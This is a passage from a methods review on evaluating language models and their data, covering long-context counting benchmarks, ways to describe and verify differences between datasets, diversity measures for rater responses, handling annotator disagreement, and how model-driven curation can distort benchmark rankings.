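The benchmark *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether a model can report shares from a single query. Its synthetic part, Oolong-synth, joins many short texts, such as film reviews or news items, into one long input. The model must infer each text's label and then answer questions such as which label is most common, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The number of texts in a 128,000-token input ranges from about 300 for film reviews to about 2,700 for short statements.

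The individual texts are easy. Bertsch and colleagues chose tasks that they could do without difficulty themselves, and removed the few texts that two weaker models both mislabelled. Scores still fell sharply as the inputs grew:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
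| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

To find the cause, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for each text, so that they only had to find the relevant texts and count them. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The main difficulty was therefore keeping track of many items rather than understanding each one. Real prompts are harder to categorise than these texts, so labelling errors would matter more.

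Some failures were easy to see, which makes them less dangerous to a developer than a wrong number stated confidently. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 largely because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its token limit while reasoning.

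The scoring is also stricter than a developer needs. For a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count that is off by 10 earns 0.06 out of 1. In a set of 2,700 items, that error is less than half a percentage point, which hardly matters in a description of a dataset. Questions about which label is most common don't have this problem.

Newer models do better, especially when they can run programs. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 64% of 50 Oolong questions correctly when it read the 128,000-token inputs directly. As a coding agent that could open the input as a file and run commands on it, it answered 86% correctly, and the cost per question fell from $0.69 to $0.22. Each score is uncertain by at least 10 points because there were only 50 questions. However, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar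 pattern on 199 questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2% when it received the whole text in one query, while a coding agent built on it scored 71.8%.

Given the low cost, the agent may not have read every item. It may have labelled some with keyword rules, which can miss typos and synonyms as the old wordlists did. *LCM* (2026) describes a safer method. The main model writes one instruction, and a program uses a cheaper model to apply it to every line of a file and stores the answers in a fixed format. The program skips no items, and ordinary code can count the answers. The method resembles the spreadsheet function that Google staff tried in 2024, except that a model decides when to use it.

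### Describing how two datasets differ

For comparisons, researchers had found a way to combine a model's suggestions with counting before chatbots were common. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used one model to propose differences and another to check them:

1. A program picks five texts from each dataset, often favouring ones that are easy to tell apart.
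2. GPT-3 completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1…", for example with "is more positive". Repeating this with different texts gives 60 proposals.
3. For each proposal, a second model, the *verifier*, compares 400 random pairs, with one text from each dataset. It decides whether the text from group 1 fits the description better.
4. The program keeps the five proposals with the highest scores.

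The verifier judges each pair in both orders. If it answers yes when the group 1 text comes first and no when the texts are swapped, the pair scores 1. The opposite answers score 0, and two identical answers score 0.5. A verifier that always answers yes therefore gives every proposal an average of 0.5, the score for no difference.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of text collections for which people had already described the difference. They counted a pair as a success if at least one of the five proposals had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human description. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model succeeded on 7% of the pairs without the verifier. Their results imply that adding the verifier raised this to 31%, with the same model proposing the differences. Training that model for the task raised the success rate to 61%, and a larger trained model reached 76%.

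Sometimes the system's description was better than the human one. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described one group as film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which is how SUBJ's creators had built it. Researchers had overlooked this in several later papers. A model could do well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries rather than subjectivity.

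A description can score highly by separating two datasets without identifying the most important difference between them. For example, "people need shelter" could separate news about earthquakes from other news, but it would be a misleading summary of the difference.

### Reading topics from a model's internal features

A newer method uses a language model's internal computations instead of asking a model for proposals. While a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild these numbers from a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. To name a feature, another language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

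*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares datasets using about 61,500 named features from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama processes each text once, and a program calculates the share of texts in each dataset that activate each feature. The features whose shares differ most between datasets become the candidate differences. A language model condenses these into at most ten statements, and a judge checks each statement against every text.

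With this method, Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in users' questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. On average, the method found larger differences than two methods that used only language models and cost two to eight times as much. A larger difference isn't always more useful, though. The features tended to pick out specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models proposed broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning.

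Counting features was also more consistent. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature counts revealed the patterns, but a language model given the whole collection found them in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others, even with the randomness in its answers set to zero. A developer can test any one-query summary the same way, by shuffling the items and asking again. If a theme disappears, the first summary was unreliable on that theme.

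The method can only find what the features cover. Goodfire, the company that supplied them, had removed a significant portion of the harmful ones, so a safety team could miss the content it most wants to find. The features' names can also be unclear. When the known difference was that one set of answers had a more organised tone, one of the top features was named "Q/A transition points in educational content".

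### Checking a summary by counting

Whichever procedure produced a summary, a developer can check its claims in the same way:

1. Turn each claim into a yes-or-no question about a single item. "Users often want medical advice for relatives" becomes "Does the user want medical advice?" and "Is the advice for a relative?"
2. Draw a new random sample from the full dataset.
3. Have a model answer the questions for each item, and have people check some of the answers.
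4. Count the answers.

The sample has to be new because a summary can reflect chance features of the items it was based on. If three of 200 prompts happened to mention beekeeping, the summary might include beekeeping as a theme, and counting mentions in the same 200 prompts would seem to confirm it, with a share of 1.5%.

Suppose 30 of 400 new prompts ask for medical advice. The share is 7.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If 12 of those 30 want the advice for a relative, that is 40%, but the true figure could be from about 22% to 58%. Claims about part of a dataset need larger samples. With 4,000 prompts and the same proportions, the margin on the 40% would shrink from about 18 points to 6. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, asking both questions about all 4,000 would cost 80 cents. These margins cover only sampling error, so the developer may still need to correct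 the counts for labelling errors.

To check a difference, the developer asks the same question about both datasets without telling the judge which dataset each item came from. If 30 of 400 prompts from last year and 50 of 400 from this year ask for medical advice, the increase is 5 percentage points, give or take about 4. If the developer tests many proposed differences, some will appear by chance, so surprising ones are worth checking on another sample.

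This check doesn't work for claims about the whole dataset. For example, testing "The prompts are repetitive" requires a search for duplicates, because the claim isn't true or false of any single prompt.

Counting also can't reveal a topic that the summary left out. The developer should add questions about topics that would cause problems if missed, whether or not the summary mentions them. If none of 600 random prompts is about eating disorders, the topic's share is probably below 0.5%, assuming the judge would have recognised one. In a set of 100,000, that could still mean nearly 500 prompts. A better way to find topics that rare is to write a few example prompts and search the embeddings of the whole dataset for similar ones.

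## Measuring how diverse raters' responses are

Another question in the Google study was "How diverse are the responses generated by raters?", which can mean several things. Suppose a developer asks a group of people "Should cannabis be legal?" Their answers may differ in wording, or in content, meaning the positions they take and the reasons they give. If the developer then asks them to score a chatbot's answer to the same question, their scores may differ too.

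How diverse the raters are doesn't determine how diverse their responses are. Raters from 50 countries can all give the same answer, and ten students from one class can split five to five. A developer who recruits a varied panel to get varied answers still has to check whether the answers vary.

### Varied wording

The usual measure of varied wording is *distinct-n*, the number of different n-grams in the responses divided by the total number of n-grams. Take two sets of answers:

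- One opinion: "It should be legal", "It ought to be allowed", "I see no reason to ban it"
- Three opinions: "It should be legal", "It should not be legal", "It should be legal only on prescription"

Each set has 16 words. The first contains 12 different words, so its score for single words is 12/16, or 0.75. The second contains eight, so its score is 0.50. For pairs of adjacent words, the scores are 1 and 0.62. The first set scores as more diverse on both measures, even though it expresses one opinion and the second expresses three.

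Distinct-n can reveal raters who reuse stock phrases. The score tends to fall as a collection grows, because common words such as "it" keep recurring, so developers should compare scores only between collections of similar size.

### Varied content

Researchers mostly use embeddings to measure how diverse the content of responses is. The simplest measure is the *average embedding distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses. Very different collections can have the same average. The average distance is 0.18 if 90 of 100 responses are identical and the other ten are copies of one unrelated response, or if all 100 are mild rewordings of each other, with a similarity of 0.82 for every pair.

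*The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows an idea from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. For *n* responses, a program calculates the score as follows:

1. It puts the similarity of every pair of responses in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by *n*.
2. It calculates the table's *eigenvalues*. These are *n* numbers that add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the collection that follows one independent pattern.
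3. It calculates the entropy of these shares, −Σ λ ln λ, where λ is each eigenvalue in turn.
4. It takes the exponential of the entropy.

The score is 1 if all the responses are identical and *n* if they are all unrelated. Suppose there are three responses, the first two have similarity *s*, and the third is unrelated to both. The eigenvalues are then (1 + *s*)/3, (1 − *s*)/3 and 1/3. If the first two are identical, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the score is about 1.9. It is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct responses appears twice and the other only once. If *s* is 0.9, the score is about 2.2.

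| Three responses | Similarity of the three pairs | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, one unrelated | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Two nearly identical, one unrelated | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| All somewhat similar | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| All unrelated | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The third row matters most for raters because their answers to one question share a topic, so even different opinions may have a similarity of about 0.7. Three raters with different opinions would then get about the same Vendi score as two identical responses and one unrelated one. The score means little unless the developer compares it with the score of another set of answers to the same question.

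Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of this kind in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They divided diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built series of 10,000-item datasets in which only one of these properties changed. In one series, for example, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. A good measure should rank the datasets in each series in order of diversity.

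Average distance is the most widely used measure, but several others beat it on all three components. Graph entropy, which links the embeddings in a network and summarises its structure, was the best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. The real texts in this benchmark were about different Wikipedia topics, so the results don't show which measures would detect a wider range of opinions on a single topic.

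### Opposite opinions with similar embeddings

Embeddings often place opposing statements close together when they share a topic and nearly all their words, such as "It should be legal" and "It should not be legal". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which human raters gave a similarity of 0.96 to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

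One of the nine models gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The Vendi score is then 1.35 for two people who agree and 1.14 for two who contradict each other.

That example is worse than average, but among sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, the embedding models put the paraphrase closer than the negation only 77% of the time. In longer texts, a "not" can matter even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

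*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an embedding model's handling of negation by training it further on examples that a language model wrote. Cao instead gave more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation, but only for tasks where negation matters, because a search by topic should find both sides of an argument.

### Grouping answers by position

A language model can read the answers and group them by position:

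1. A person writes a list of positions, or edits one that a model has proposed from a sample. The list needs a place for answers that take no clear position.
2. A judge assigns each answer to a position.
3. A program counts the answers in each group.
4. People label a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the developer compares the two.

The developer can turn the counts into an effective number of positions by taking the exponential of the entropy of the shares. This equals the Vendi score if two answers have a similarity of 1 when they take the same position and 0 otherwise. If 60% of raters want cannabis to be legal, 30% don't and 10% want it only on prescription, the effective number is about 2.5. The shares are worth reporting too, because very different panels can have similar effective numbers. A panel split equally between two positions gives 2.0, and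 a panel with 80% on one position and 5% on each of four others gives 2.2.

Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ArguAgent*, needed this kind of grouping for classroom software that brings together students who disagree. They switched from embeddings to a language model because embeddings failed to separate "Objects DO change shape" from "Objects DON'T change shape". As a preliminary check, one person sorted 200 answers into three positions, and the researchers compared this sorting with the claims the model had extracted. However, the researchers had written the answers themselves, and the check used fixed positions, whereas in use the model has to identify the positions a class has taken.

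*Cohen's kappa*, the measure of agreement beyond chance from the section on categories, can show how a judge compares with people. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) tested four language models on whether Reddit posts favoured or opposed building data centres. The best model's average kappa with two human reviewers was above 0.6, while the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.786. The model was therefore usable, but it agreed with the reviewers less than they agreed with each other. The model found no position in 57% of the 798 posts, so labelling every post "for" or "against" would have attributed opinions to many posts that expressed none.

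A judge can also split one position into several. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a language model and two researchers looked for themes in 127 survey answers. The model found most of the same themes as the researchers and added two useful ones, but it also produced many near-duplicates. Counting its themes without merging them would have overestimated the diversity of the answers.

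If the judge has made up its own list of positions, people are unlikely to produce the same labels. Instead, they can read pairs of answers and decide whether both take the same position. The sample should include pairs with similar wording that the judge put in different groups, and pairs with different wording that it put in the same group.

Sorting responses into groups doesn't record how strongly each opinion is held. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) instead scores messages about climate change on a continuous scale, using embeddings trained to reflect a writer's position. The scores correlated moderately with the researchers' own ratings of 100 messages. They were less reliable for sceptical messages, so estimates of how divided a group is might be inaccurate.

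### Disagreement in scores

The standard measure of agreement between scores is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two raters. It equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data.

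Suppose two raters score four answers from 1 to 5, and their pairs of scores are (1, 2), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 5). The squared differences within these pairs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The average squared difference across all possible pairs of the eight scores is 4.57, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57, or 0.89.

Now suppose all four answers are good, and the scores are (4, 5), (4, 4), (5, 4) and (5, 5). The raters differ by as much as before, but the expected disagreement is only 0.57, so alpha falls to 0.125. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters disagree a lot or that the answers are about equally good. To show how much the raters disagree, a developer should also report the spread of scores for each answer.

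A common rule is that data is reliable if alpha is at least 0.80. In Kleiman and colleagues' study, four trained people reached 0.817 when scoring the quality of the arguments in 27 of the invented student answers, after discussing their disagreements on a practice set. A target of 0.80 is sensible when raters are applying a rubric. A developer who asks raters which of two poems is better has no reason to expect an alpha that high, and reaching it might be a cause for concern.

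### PRISM

Most collections of human ratings record little about the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted a language model to behave. Most then held about six conversations with chatbots on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset covers 8,011 conversations and 21 models.

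How much a panel's opinions vary depends on the question as well as on who is in the panel. In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were more divided on whether a model should share their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

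Kirk and colleagues included samples from the UK and the US meant to match each country's census for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran separate studies in 33 countries to stop the countries with the most available workers from dominating. The whole sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

PRISM is better for studying who prefers what than for measuring disagreement about a particular answer. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely rated the same answer. If Brazilians gave a model lower scores than Germans did, they might have liked it less, asked it harder questions or been stricter with the slider. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

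### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many ratings of the same answers and measured how varied the answers were. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success. They generated 50 answers to each request with each of more than 70 models, and report results for 25 of the models in detail.

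In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced an identical motto. A developer who uses several models to get a range of answers may therefore get less variety than expected.

It is harder to tell how much less diverse the answers are. Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar than that. They had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 requests, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs of answers with different main ideas had a median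 similarity of 0.70. When a program grouped the answers by their embeddings instead, pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72.

An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what one would expect if they had different ideas. The higher figures suggest some real repetition, because pairs of answers in the original study were two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

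The original paper's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time", for which it described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers and found that 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. The models were therefore repetitive, but mostly repeated one idea rather than two. People might be repetitive here too, since the river is a very old metaphor for time, but neither study included human answers for comparison.

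The critique also shows that embedding measures can overstate an increase in the variety of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective rank of the embeddings, a close relative of the Vendi score, nearly tripled, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. The labelling model couldn't classify about 40% of the new answers, so the true number of ideas may have risen more.

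### Judging where people disagree

In the other half of their study, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

The researchers then compared the average human rating with scores from language models, including four used as judges and six *reward models*, which are trained to predict people's preferences. Correlations with the human average fell substantially for the answers on which people disagreed most, and also fell for answers that people rated about equally.

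Some of this fall would occur even if the judges were just as accurate on these answers. If true quality and a judge's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across all the answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.71. In a group of similar answers, where quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.32. The human average is also less precise when the individual ratings are more spread out. The results are a good reason not to trust a judge's ranking of such answers, but weaker evidence that judges have particular difficulty with disagreement.

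### Raters who use language models

If raters get their answers from a language model, the developer is partly measuring the diversity of that model's answers. To test how often this happens, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They recorded copying, pasting and typing, and flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere.

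In the basic five-minute survey, 8% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific were flagged for possible model use, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm which participants had used a model, but errors in the flags are unlikely to explain such a large gap. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

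A typical flagged answer mentioned four themes, while a typical unflagged one mentioned only one. But the flagged answers were more similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the unflagged answers. Their greater length (a median of 31 words against 12) may account for some of this similarity. A developer who counts the themes in each answer could conclude that raters with AI help are more diverse, even though their answers as a group cover a narrower range.

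Participants' answers showed a similar pattern when they were asked to name a dinner guest. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist or technologist. That group most often named someone they knew, such as a relative who had died.

Efforts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none were flagged, but only four of 50 had been flagged without that request. When the researchers disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to have used a model. Another 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Disabling pasting may have led some participants to write careless answers instead of using a model.

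Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen signs of language model use. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast answers, but speed may be a poor clue. In Xu and Malkin's study, the flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

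Fourteen of the 44 researchers treated similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of AI use. If a developer deletes similar answers for this reason, the remaining answers will look more diverse even if every rater was honest. Evidence of AI use from outside the text, such as pasting, is safer. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that models had written most of a small set of answers they collected from people for comparison, so they did not use the set.

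### Can models predict disagreement?

A developer who can afford only one rating per item might ask a language model to predict where people would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models received the raters' instructions and estimated what share of people would give an item a particular label. The items came from five datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

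The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement. The best result was 0.46 for hate speech but only 0.23 for chatbot preferences, where the predictions explained about 5% of the variation in disagreement. Small models trained on thousands of human ratings did better on hate speech (0.55) and on all three emotion datasets, but their correlation for chatbot preferences was only 0.02.

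Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting its answers. If 60% of people would choose a label, the model can correctly name it as the most likely one all ten times, which would make it look as if everyone agreed.

Ni and colleagues also tested the models on items that had split raters between 50–50 and 67–33. Always guessing an even split on these items would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points, but the language models' average errors were larger than that on all five datasets. Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse on these items than ordinary chat models. In 40 examples the researchers read, the reasoning models' explanations were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the instructions in the same way. Newer models may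 do better, but a developer should test them on items with several human ratings before relying on them.

Varying a model's instructions may roughly indicate which texts people will disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most models changed their labels between prompts more often on texts that had divided people, though Mistral's model did the opposite. People also disagreed more about longer texts, but text length did not significantly predict disagreement among the models. Models and people may therefore be inconsistent about the same texts for different reasons.

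### Noise or information

Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment offensive and three don't. According to *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), standard practice is to remove such disagreement, for example by majority vote or by having someone decide. A majority vote would label the comment "offensive", and the label wouldn't record that three raters disagreed. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) traces this practice to the long-standing assumption that every item has one true label.

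That assumption is correct for many items. If three of ten raters say that a leap year has 365 days, they are wrong, and recording a 70–30 split would make the data worse. Some disagreement comes from inattentive raters, like the contractor mentioned earlier who chose responses at random. Random answers raise most measures of diversity, so a developer who keeps every rating may mistake the least careful raters for the most original ones.

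One reason to keep disagreement between raters is that much of it isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes mistakes, such as misread instructions, from real differences in judgement. It cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were plain errors. A majority vote would have removed the real differences along with the mistakes, and a model trained on the result would learn only what the majority likes.

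Disagreement can also follow a pattern, which random errors would not. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effect of difficult items from that of individual raters' habits. In its case study, raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and some were consistently stricter than others. This doesn't prove that every rater was right, since people can be consistently wrong.

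*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model meant to remove raters' errors while keeping their differences of opinion. The model uses information about raters' backgrounds to estimate which labels are noise and which reflect a systematic difference between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods did when groups disagreed. However, it depends on having data about the groups that matter. If opinions on cannabis depend on whether a rater has used it, and the developer recorded only age and nationality, the model could classify real disagreement as noise.

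Both approaches need more raters than developers often use. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, three random raters will all agree 28% of the time, which hides the division. A majority of the three will prefer B 35% of the time. Three ratings therefore can't reliably show whether an item is disputed.

When a question has a correct answer, it makes sense to settle disagreements and record that answer. For questions of taste or values, the developer should keep each person's rating, because individual ratings can't be recovered from a majority. Developers still need to remove careless raters, but an unusual opinion is poor evidence of carelessness. A fairer check is to include a few easy questions with known answers and repeat some items later. Someone who gets the easy questions wrong, or reverses most of their opinions within an hour, probably wasn't reading.

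## Whether automated curation makes evaluations less valid

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that its scores measure what its makers say they measure. A spelling test of only short words could be marked without error and still be poor evidence of how well someone spells. Curation affects validity because it determines which items a test includes.

The argument against giving this work to language models has four premises:

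1. What a curator keeps, drops and labels partly decides what a score measures.
2. A curating model's errors are systematic, not random.
3. Those errors overlap with the errors of the models under test, above all within one *family*, a group of models that one developer has built from similar designs and data.
4. Ordinary checks don't reveal the problem.

If all four are true, a developer can publish a precise score that measures the wrong thing without noticing. Each is at least partly true, but much of the evidence is about models that score answers rather than models that choose or label test items.

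### Validity in published benchmarks

Many benchmarks have weak validity regardless of how their makers curated them. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that they were valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

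Some of these problems come from choosing items for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review also relied on a language model to select articles. A keyword search found 2,189 articles, GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and people then accepted 445. On 50 human-labelled articles, the model's F1 score was 84%. If its precision was about 85%, as the later human screening suggests, its recall was about 83%, and it discarded perhaps 90 benchmarks that belonged in the review. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have introduced undetected systematic errors.

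Even in the worst case, those errors would not change the review's conclusion. The share of benchmarks that came with evidence of validity would be 44% instead of 53% if none of the 90 missing benchmarks had such evidence, and 61% if all of them did.

### How selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots is more helpful and collects 10,000 prompts from users. Of these, 7,000 are clear and 3,000 are unclear, such as "wont open since the update". A good chatbot can deal with an unclear prompt, for example by asking which program won't open. Chatbot A answers 84% of the clear prompts well but 50% of the unclear ones. Chatbot B answers 80% of the clear prompts well and 70% of the unclear ones.

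The developer asks a curating model to remove prompts that are too unclear to use. The model removes 2,400 of the unclear prompts and mistakenly removes 200 of the clear ones.

| Test set | Clear prompts | Unclear prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before curation | 7,000 | 3,000 | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| After curation | 6,800 | 600 | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| 2,600 prompts dropped at random | about 5,180 | about 2,220 | about 73.8% | about 77.0% |

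The curating model reduced the share of unclear prompts from 30% to 8%, which turned Model B's 3.2-point lead over Model A into a 2.0-point deficit. Model A scores 4 points higher than Model B on clear prompts and 20 points lower on unclear ones, so the two tie when unclear prompts make up a sixth of the test. Dropping the same number of prompts at random would have made both scores slightly less precise but would not have changed the expected ranking.

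Whether the curating model made a mistake depends on what the developer says about the result. The developer would be right to say that Model A is better at answering well-written questions, but wrong to say that it is more helpful to their users, even though the curated test seems to support that claim.

Small changes in the data can also alter real rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports this for rankings built from people's votes between answers, including votes on web design and search. But the method looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so it shows how fragile a ranking is, not how much ordinary curation would change it.

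The best objection is that every test involves selection, and a model's selection can improve a test. When BenchBuilder used GPT-4-Turbo to choose 250 prompts from WildChat, the resulting rankings matched human ones far better than rankings from 250 random prompts did. A curator does influence the test, but whether that influence does harm depends on the curator's errors.

### Errors that don't cancel out

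Systematic errors accumulate over thousands of items instead of mostly cancelling out as random errors do. Language models make systematic errors when they score answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the model chose a different winner when the order changed.

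Random mistakes alone would not produce a rate that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The judges favoured whichever answer came first, choosing it 78% of the time.

There is also evidence from curation itself. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied test sets from which a program had removed the questions that a particular model found easy. Developers do this when a test has become too easy to tell good models apart. The researchers used four datasets and 18 models. For each model, the procedure was as follows:

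1. The program took the model's internal representation of every question.
2. It trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those representations.
3. It removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few more could go.
4. The researchers tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

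On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed depending on which one did the filtering.

Stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models came to depend on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but a test made up of mislabelled questions would count wrong answers as correct.

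Some of the reordering was probably noise. Phang and colleagues point out that when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking. The study is also old, and its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The filter was meant to keep questions that a model failed, which is different from asking a chatbot to remove unclear or repeated prompts.

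A systematic error does not always harm a comparison. If a curating model drops every question about chess and all the tested models are equally good at chess, the ranking stays the same. A developer can also turn some systematic errors into random ones. For example, if the curating model favours items that appear early, shuffling them stops it from always favouring the same prompts. Shuffling doesn't help with errors that depend on content, such as the refusals to process sensitive prompts that Google practitioners reported.

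### Errors shared with the models under test

In the filtering experiment, filtering put the model used to do it at the greatest disadvantage. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the questions that remained after the same pre-trained model was used to filter them. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had little room to fall, dropped several places in the ranking of 18.

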